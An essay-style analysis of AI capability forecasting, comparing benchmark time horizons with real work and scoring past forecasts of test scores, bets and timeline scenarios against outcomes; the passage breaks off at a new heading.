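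The test also shows that a good ranking of models reveals little about how well they perform. An employer needs to know whether the best model's work is acceptable, but no point on the ECI's scale corresponds to acceptable work. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argued that even benchmarks built from realistic work, such as GDPval, are a flawed way to predict when AI will do people's jobs.

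### Whether the gap is constant or widening

As with messy tasks, a constant gap between tests and real work would only make the forecast date later. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* relies on this in arguing that even if its absolute measurements are off by a factor of ten, the trend would lead in under a decade to agents that do many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

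If tests overstate the task length by a constant factor $R$, and horizons double every $d$ months, a given length arrives at work later by

$$\text{delay} = d \cdot \log_2 R$$

Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI and a doubling time of 4.3 months give a delay of about 22 months.

A widening gap is harder to correct for. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 9.2 doublings from 16 minutes. The 80% length at work will reach a month in 3.3 years if it doubles every 4.3 months, but will take more than six years if it doubles every eight months, even though both forecasts start from the same gap.

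As evidence that the gap is widening, Naam cites OpenAI's 80% task length, which grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Four months is a short test, because the five-point rule predicts slightly less than one doubling in that time, and changes in what researchers delegate could plausibly hide or exaggerate an effect of that size.

OpenAI's published rates for March and October cover a longer period. Applying the same two-point curve to both months gives these task lengths:

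| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.6 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Epoch AI's trend and the five-point rule predict 3.1-fold growth in task length over seven months. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen faster since August 2025, by 16.4 points a year according to iXBT, which would imply 3.8-fold growth. Compared with either prediction, task lengths at a 35% success rate grew about as fast as expected, those at 50% grew somewhat more slowly, and those at 80% grew much more slowly.

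The 80% row is the weakest because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones in the two groups. But it agrees with Naam's finding, and suggests that agents improved a lot on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Their reliability might really have stalled, or impossible requests and broken tools could limit the success rate on short tasks, however good the model is.

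OpenAI's research tasks can also be treated as one more benchmark in the ECI, using the same figures. The ECI trend rises about eight points in seven months. The odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled over that time, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.13. This is between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, so success on these tasks rose with the ECI at a normal rate for a benchmark.

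At that slope, agents would succeed at 80% of these tasks after another 12 ECI points, or about ten months. If the 80% length instead keeps doubling every 19 months, as in the table, it will take more than five years to reach the middle of the same group. Both forecasts use the same four percentages from OpenAI. They differ so much because success on long tasks has been catching up with success on short ones, and nobody knows whether that will continue.

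The evidence therefore suggests a large gap between test scores and performance on real work, but does not firmly establish that the gap is widening. Performance on real work also seems to be improving. Agents' success on long research tasks at OpenAI at least doubled in seven months, though changes in delegation may explain part of the increase.

The gap may widen as tasks get longer. Lee points out that longer tasks more often depend on other people, have goals that change along the way and produce results whose quality people dispute. A test made of separate, checkable tasks could therefore miss more of the difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* counts the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

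Better tests from outside the companies would help only partly. Naam credits METR with working on the problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, published on 20 November. But those evaluations cover public models, and outsiders can't see the requests that researchers inside the companies make.

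OpenAI and Google could test for widening more directly by keeping a random sample of old requests, with the code and files as they were at the time, and giving the same sample to each new model. Because the tasks would stay the same, researchers delegating harder work could not explain why success rose more slowly than the ECI predicts. People would have to grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

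## How forecasts of test scores have fared

Premise 3, that the trend will hold over the span of the forecast, is easiest to check when the target is a test score, because the result is known within a year or two and can be checked without deciding what it means for real work. Researchers have collected such forecasts since 2021. Most of the forecasts that missed were too low, but some for 2025 were very close and a few were too high.

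### Forecasts by judgement

#### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy, to forecast scores on four benchmarks. Two of them were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. For each benchmark, the forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score as of 30 June in each of the next four years.

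Forecasters predicted that the top scores in June 2022 would be 12.7% on MATH, up from a record of 6.9%, and 57.1% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Their forecasts were also somewhat too low for a video benchmark, but somewhat too high for one that tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

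The MATH forecast was 38 points too low because of a result published on the day the forecasts resolved. That day, Minerva's developers reported that the model, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, had scored 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been nearly six points too high if it had resolved a day earlier. The forecasters hadn't expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly early to Steinhardt.

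Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the MMLU error but doesn't explain the MATH error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. Their forecast for 2026 placed 50.3%, the score reached in 2022, at around the 75th percentile.

A commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that the forecasters had reason to be less certain. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by then, and scores on a new benchmark can rise quickly. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

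Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated the MMLU score. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing systems would already score 74.2%.

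Steinhardt had listed improvements that might add about 14 points to the record MATH score, bringing it to about 64%. He forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data. His median was still above 69.6%, so his other reasoning, which drew partly on the overall trend, must have raised it and helped correct for the omission.

The outcome also depended on the rules about tools. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code, but that result wouldn't have counted because the contest allowed no calculators. A forecaster who judged the model correctly but misunderstood which tools it could use could have missed by about 15 points.

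#### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on general forecasting questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later occurred:

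| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They don't seem to have been pessimistic about technology in general, because both groups expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Some participants were aware of the risk of underestimating AI, and one cited Steinhardt's first results as a reason not to underestimate future progress.

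Across all 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters didn't beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the median beat the algorithm either. Most of the questions were about subjects other than AI scores, including rare events and slow-moving quantities, which suit simple algorithms, so the comparison only weakly supports extrapolating AI scores.

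#### The survey for 2025

The best results for human judgement come from a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) and 20 too low on Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions).

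The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, depending on the benchmark.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it, so the errors largely cancelled out. The Epoch AI reviewer had expected models to clearly exceed 50% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but the best score was 40.7%.

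Some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend in Cybench scores. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity test because of the scrutiny they might attract. Forecasts of published scores therefore depend partly on what forecasters expect developers to publish.

People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted higher scores than people who expected this to happen later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The accuracy of their predictions for the next year's scores was therefore little evidence of whose longer-term forecast was better.

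#### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the forecast for 2026 was too low.

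The forecast error looks smaller when counted in problems solved. According to a commenter, the relevant set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. At the time of the survey, the best models had solved one problem each. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, the earlier models had already solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one model only from three to five.

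In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The METR chart that Naam used in November shows four hours for the same model, which would put it above all three medians.

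Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original trend. A doubling time of 4.3 months would have given almost six hours. The panel's starting record was also out of date, because Claude Mythos Preview already existed but was missing from the chart.

The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. The horizon was about three hours in spring 2026, so even with a doubling time of seven months it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The panel may have been allowing for a slowdown, but METR's record so far gives no reason to expect one that large.

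### Forecasts by formula

Statistical methods replace judgement with an equation that researchers can test on past data. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) used training compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Owen could predict overall performance across many tasks but not performance on individual tasks, according to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025).

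Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws predict a model's results on some benchmarks from its results on others. They are useful for estimating a missing score, but a forecaster can't use them this way for a new family of models until someone has tested some of its members. Applying the laws to compute alone avoids this wait but leaves out improvements in algorithms between families, so the forecasts are too low.

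#### One step or two

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods that predict the best score on a benchmark. Two of them use one step. They fit an S-shaped curve directly from release date or training compute, $x$, to the score, $y$:

$$y = \sigma(ax + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same logistic function that the ECI uses. The other four methods use two steps, with a general measure of ability, $z$, in between:

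$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

For $z$ they tried the first principal component of scores on other benchmarks, and the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick which of two models' answers they prefer. The rating summarises these choices.

Suppose the best rating is 1300 and rises by 100 points a year. If a benchmark's S-curve gives a score of 12% at a rating of 1300, 50% at 1400 and 88% at 1500, the forecast is 50% in one year and 88% in two. Forecasters can fit the straight line for the best rating over time using frontier models that nobody has run on this benchmark. They can fit the S-curve using weaker models that have been run on it, because the relation between ability and score should be the same for those models. A one-step forecast uses only the few frontier models that have been run on the benchmark.

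#### The backtest

Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next. They then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors on frontier models, in percentage points, were:

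| Measure of ability in between | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using the release date to predict the first principal component, and then that component to predict test scores, reduced the error by about a third compared with using the date alone. This supports using a combined score to predict individual tests. But an intermediate measure doesn't always help, since predicting the Chatbot Arena rating from compute, and then test scores from the rating, gave the worst result. The backtest also had few frontier models to test on, and some of the periods were as short as two months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

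#### What happened to the forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to predict scores on three benchmarks in January 2026. They preferred the ratings to the principal component because almost every publicly available frontier model had a rating. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best available one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

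They predicted that models with the best harness would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. By the end of 2025 the best scores were 80.9% and 82%, according to Epoch AI. They predicted 0.73 on RE-Bench, where 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts, and the best score was 1.13.

The RE-Bench comparison makes the error look somewhat larger than it was. The forecast relied on results that METR had obtained with little effort to get the best out of the models, and the 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out reasoning models' use of extra computing power.

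They also predicted when each score would reach a higher level, so we can roughly express the errors in time. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than they expected, since their curve reached 80.9% three or four months before the end of 2025. Progress on Cybench was about six months ahead of their curve, which reaches 82% in about July 2026. Progress on RE-Bench was nearly a year and a half ahead, since their curve doesn't reach 1.13 until the middle of 2027.

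One forecast gave a 95% range of August 2025 to May 2033 for the date when a model would match human experts on RE-Bench. The outcome fell within it, but a range of almost eight years is of very little use for planning.

### METR's doubling times

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days, but only 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* estimates tenfold yearly growth, equivalent to a doubling every 3.6 months. Forecasters therefore have to choose between the whole record, which gives a slower trend and includes models as old as GPT-2, and a shorter record with fewer models.

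Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months from there would bring the horizon to about three hours by February 2026, and doubling every 4.3 months would bring it to about seven hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The seven-month projection is below the whole interval and doesn't reach 12 hours until about March 2027. The 4.3-month projection is also below the estimate but within the interval.

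Opus 4.6 alone is weak evidence for an even faster trend. Its estimated time horizon was twice as long as GPT-5.2's two months earlier, but Lee reports that METR's David Rein told people to take the warnings about noise seriously. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of the 50% horizon for 2026 that already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

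The outcomes can also change after METR publishes them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting a mistake in the statistical model shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress. The correction affected older models less, so it made the recent trend slightly flatter.

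A bigger problem for forecasters is that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite of the time. One more doubling of the 50% horizon from Opus 4.6 would exceed that limit. For most of 2026, someone who predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours and someone who predicted 100 hours could not reliably find out who was closer. Forecasts of the 80% horizon remained testable for longer, since the best models were still about two doublings below 16 hours on that measure.

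In November Kinniment and colleagues published results from a larger suite. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. A doubling time from tasks with checkable answers is therefore not a sound basis for forecasting scores on these newer tasks until METR has tested several generations of models on them.

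### Extending the ECI from December 2025

GPT-5.2 Pro had an ECI of 154.7 in December 2025, when Epoch AI's estimate of the trend was about 15 points a year. Extending that line by eleven months gives

$$154.7 + 15 \times \tfrac{11}{12} \approx 168$$

for November 2026. The reported record is Claude Fable 5.2's 174, between five and six points higher. The line doesn't reach 174 until about the end of March 2027, so the forecast was four or five months late. The best score actually rose at a rate of about 21 points a year.

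Epoch AI re-estimated the index in the meantime, so the 154.7 and the 174 come from different editions. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change to the Bayesian method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. New benchmark results could have moved them further. Starting the forecast from GPT-5 removes part of this problem, because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150 in every edition. Adding fifteen months of growth at 15 points a year to that score gives 169, which is still five points below the 174.

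Noise in the newest scores probably can't explain a gap of that size either. With the new method, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, even though the two are only three points apart.

The December line was accurate for the first six months. It gives about 162 for June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. It gives 166 for September, when GPT-6 Astra was released, and that model now scores 169. But the June score comes from the old method and the later scores from the new one. If the change raised the newest models' scores by a point or two, it accounts for some of the apparent speed-up since June.

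Some separate evidence points to a real acceleration at Anthropic, which made Fable 5.2. METR reviewed the company's internal data from August to October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the ECI record had sped up by the same factor, it would have reached about 181 in November. The actual score is about halfway between that and the old line.

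The public can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The data also included unreleased models, which may put Anthropic's index ahead of one that covers only public models. METR added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is.

### Whether combined scores were easier to predict

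An error of six percentage points on SWE-bench Verified can't be compared directly with an error of six ECI points, but both can be expressed in months. About a year ahead, the ECI line was off by four or five months. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were off by three or four months on SWE-bench Verified, six on Cybench and about seventeen on RE-Bench, so the forecast of the combined score was more accurate than those for Cybench and RE-Bench.

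This comparison is small, and it is uneven because Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in advance, the ECI line was calculated after the fact, and the two cover different periods. The stronger evidence is Owen's finding that scores are more predictable across many tasks than on one. This is to be expected, because a jump on one benchmark, such as the 43 points Minerva added to the MATH record in a day, has much less effect on a score that combines dozens.

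Combining many tasks of a similar kind doesn't give the same protection. METR's time horizon summarises more than 200 tasks, yet by February 2026 the trend line that doubled every seven months was over a year behind the actual results. Most of those tasks involve software, so a better way of training models to write code can affect nearly all of them at once.

### Whether the errors ran low

The main forecasts and their outcomes are:

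| Made | Method | Target | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% | Too low |
| 2022 | XPT domain experts | Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% chance | achieved | Too low |
| Around the start of 2025 | Survey median | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
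| Around the start of 2025 | Survey median | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Around the start of 2025 | Survey median | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Around the start of 2025 | Survey median | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| Around the start of 2025 | Survey median | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| 2025 | Two-step formula | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | Too high |
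| 2025 | Two-step formula | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% | Too low |
| 2025 | Two-step formula | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | Too low |
| March 2025 | Seven-month doubling | 50% time horizon, February 2026 | about 3 hours | about 12 hours | Too low |
| Late 2025 | Expert panel | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | Too low |
| December 2025 | ECI trend line | ECI, November 2026 | 168 | 174 | Too low |
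| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Still open |

Ten of the fourteen settled forecasts were too low and two were too high. The forecasts aren't independent, because several cover the same benchmark and year. An unexpected improvement in reasoning models, for example, would make most of the forecasts for 2025 too low at once.

Both of the forecasts that were too high were for SWE-bench Verified, and faults in the benchmark may partly explain why. Epoch AI doubted this, citing estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty and noting that at least one model had solved 87% of them. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the benchmark's problems. Forecasters who expected a score near 90% may have judged the models' abilities correctly but overestimated how many problems a model could solve without having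 seen the answers.

These errors are a better reason to widen the upper end of a forecast's range than to raise every forecast by a fixed amount. Raising every forecast would have helped on MATH in 2021 and with the ECI in December 2025, but it would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecasts worse. Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise, as they did on FrontierMath after seeing o3's score. For the ECI in November 2027, a reasonable range should include both 188, which assumes the usual gain of 14 points a year, and 195, which assumes the past year's 21-point gain is repeated.

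## How forecasts of wider progress have fared

Forecasts that use test scores to predict wider developments, such as dangerous AI or much faster research, take longer to resolve than forecasts of the scores themselves. Often the part about test scores is resolved while the wider claim is still open.

### The Barnett and Besiroglu bet

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a given date:

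1. A model scores above 80% on every task in MMLU.
2. A developer trains one model with more than $10^{30}$ calculations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices.
3. A model scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
4. A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.
5. An AI system wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
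6. A robot washes dishes, unloads them from a dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, reliably and at about human speed.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for the start of 2026 and odds of 3 to 1 in their favour for the start of 2030. One person took the 2026 bet, with each side staking $500. Another took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against their $500.

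Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, without waiting for the deadlines or for models to reach the required scores. Three months after Barnett's concession, the best MATH result without a calculator was still only 69.6%.

The odds are weaker evidence about short timelines than the length of the list suggests. At even odds, Barnett and Besiroglu would break even if the chance of two or more events was 50%. If the seven events were independent and equally likely, each would then have a chance of about 23%. If either all of them happened or none did, each would have a chance of 50%. So people who accept the same odds can hold quite different opinions about each event, depending on how closely they think the events are linked.

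Several commenters also objected that the bet didn't contradict the claim it was meant to rebut. Someone could think dangerous AI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2029 and still decline the bet. Barnett took the 2030 bet even though he put his chance of losing above 50%. He did so because the odds were good and he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI having a large effect on the economy.

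He later went through the seven milestones and found that he had misjudged nearly all of them. When Minerva broke the MATH record in June 2022, he downloaded the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, so it was little evidence of what larger models could do. Some incorrect programs could pass the tests in APPS. A $1 billion training run required only that the existing trend in computing power continue for a few more years. He still thought they had been fundamentally right about only one milestone, the one involving dishes.

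This affected Barnett's own forecasts unevenly. Over about two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from around 2070 to 2047. A commenter argued that losing the bet should have persuaded him of the original claim, which gave a window of 2025 to 2029. Barnett replied that regulation, war and other factors could delay the transformation of the world even after impressive software exists.

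The bet is therefore settled, but the dispute behind it remains open. The window in the original post runs until April 2029, although its author retracted the post within days and said he regretted it.

### Lifland's forecast and his critics

As part of a December 2024 forecast, Eli Lifland gave models about a 50% chance of saturating RE-Bench by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 1.13, slightly above the level of human experts. That is saturation if the term means reaching expert level, but it doesn't settle the question if the term means that the benchmark no longer separates the best models, because scores can keep rising above 1.

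The outcome hardly matters for judging Lifland, because a 50% forecast gets the same score under the usual scoring rules whether or not the event happens. The informative part of his forecast, that AI might well make algorithms improve five times as fast by the end of 2028, can't be judged yet.

The critic who thought he was too optimistic about the gaps also guessed that around 2027 or 2028 it would become clear that scaling and hill-climbing hadn't produced qualities such as taste and initiative. The critic didn't expect companies to seriously try to develop abilities they couldn't measure before then. The critic also expected no loop in which AI keeps improving itself until companies did try, or until models somehow acquired those abilities on their own.

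#### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in 2025 that AGI was not extremely likely to come within ten years. He reported that Abram Demski gave a probability of around 50% that AI with fast, unbounded self-improvement would exist by 2029. Demski admitted that his estimate depended a good deal on whom he had talked to last. His median was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo.

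In one argument, Demski used an informal combined score that ranked GPT-1 (2018) at elementary-school level, GPT-2 at middle school, GPT-3 at high school, GPT-4 at undergraduate level and Claude 3 Opus (2024) at graduate level. If that trend continued, AI would surpass the best people in every field fairly soon. Benson-Tilsen replied that models learn mostly from human writing, so progress might well stop at around human level. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

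He kept his short timeline for other reasons, including an argument from the scenario *AI 2027* that AI only has to improve at the skills that speed up AI research, and the rest can catch up later. If so, a forecast based on a combined score could even be too pessimistic, because the score also counts abilities that don't matter for speeding up research.

The two men's forecasts will be easier to compare if AGI arrives by 2029 than if it doesn't. Benson-Tilsen gave no probability for that date, but 10% would fit his position. At that figure, the outcome would favour Demski's forecast by 5 to 1 if AGI arrived by then, but Benson-Tilsen's by only 1.8 to 1 if it didn't. Benson-Tilsen could also be right about the missing ideas even if someone found them in 2030.

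### *AI 2027* on two measures

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, where Lifland also works. The project published the scenario *AI 2027*, and comparisons with events on several measures give different results.

On task length, progress is slower than in the scenario. According to Naam, the scenario predicted that models would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. Even one month of work is about 160 hours. The ECI-based estimate for OpenAI's models was about nine hours at 80% success, a little over four doublings short of that. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, progress is a year and a half behind the scenario. Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours reduces the delay to nine or ten months. Both figures take benchmark results at face value, and OpenAI's and Google's records of real work suggest a much longer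 delay. Naam does credit the scenario with warning that test tasks and real tasks might differ.

On the speed of AI research, progress seems to be ahead. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares the scenario with METR's recent estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. He puts this several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

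If both comparisons are right, AI began to speed up research considerably while it was still much worse at long tasks than the scenario assumed. That would support the forecast's date but weaken its reasoning, since task length would have been a poor guide to when AI starts to matter for research. But METR's estimate may be too high.

### Extending revenue instead of scores

In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's later forecasting model, one of its authors also considered a much simpler method, which was to extrapolate the growth of AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. This method gave a date in the early 2030s.

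Some participants thought revenue should count for more than benchmarks. Developers can raise a test score without making a more useful model, but it is harder to keep customers paying for one that doesn't help them. Revenue also has a clearer threshold, because the size of the world economy is roughly known, whereas nobody knows which ECI score or time horizon amounts to general intelligence.

Lifland replied that revenue provided much less evidence than the group's model. The answer depends on which company's revenue one extends, such as OpenAI's or Nvidia's, and on assuming steady exponential growth, although young companies' growth usually slows as they get bigger. One could allow for that slowdown by looking at other companies that grew as fast, but none came close to the size of the world economy, so their record would imply that AGI never arrives.

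His point about slowing growth makes a large difference. Revenue of $50 billion that triples every year would pass a world economy of $120 trillion in about seven years. If the logarithmic growth rate instead shrank by a fifth each year, revenue would level off at about $12 trillion, which is $3^5$, or 243, times its starting value and a tenth of the world economy. It might be hard to tell these paths apart very well from the first two or three years of data.

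A more modest proposal was to watch for revenue growth that doesn't slow as it usually does when a company gets larger, such as a company that still more than doubles its revenue each year at around $100 billion. That would suggest that successive models keep opening up new uses, which a combined score can't show. Lifland's co-author said he put some weight on both revenue and time horizons. This seems sensible to me, mainly because the two measures have different sources of error. Hill-climbing can distort test scores, while prices, competition and slow adoption can distort revenue.

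### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus asks its forecasters when someone will demonstrate a "weakly general" AI system. The question counts only a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns
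- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- learn to explore every room in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play

The median date moved later between 2025 and July 2026, while scores on most benchmarks rose. That looks odd, since modern models do some of these tasks easily.

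One likely reason is that the Metaculus question requires all four conditions to be met, so its date depends on whichever is hardest to meet. If each has an 80% chance of being met by some date, and they are independent, the chance that all four are met by then is only 41%. Barnett and Besiroglu's bet required only two of its seven milestones, so the easiest ones decided it.

Some of the conditions also have little to do with ability. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, which can easily contain more than ten SAT exams, and they have no commercial reason to remove the exams. Someone also has to choose to run an old video-game test on a general-purpose model. Rising scores on other benchmarks don't make either step much more likely.

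The median can also move later because time passes. If forecasters always think there is a 20% chance that the question will resolve in the next year, the median will always be about three years away. Each year that the question doesn't resolve then pushes the date back a year, even if nobody has become more pessimistic about AI. The crowd's date alone doesn't show how much each reason contributed, so it is weak evidence that forecasters saw progress slowing.

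### Anthropic's index as evidence about AI research

Forecasters have mostly extended combined scores to predict what AI will do later. In 2026, the slope of such a score was used as evidence about whether AI is already speeding up its own development.

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the July 2026 version sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, Anthropic told prospective investors shortly before METR's assessment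 appeared that it "may imminently meet" this definition.

#### Why the slope became important

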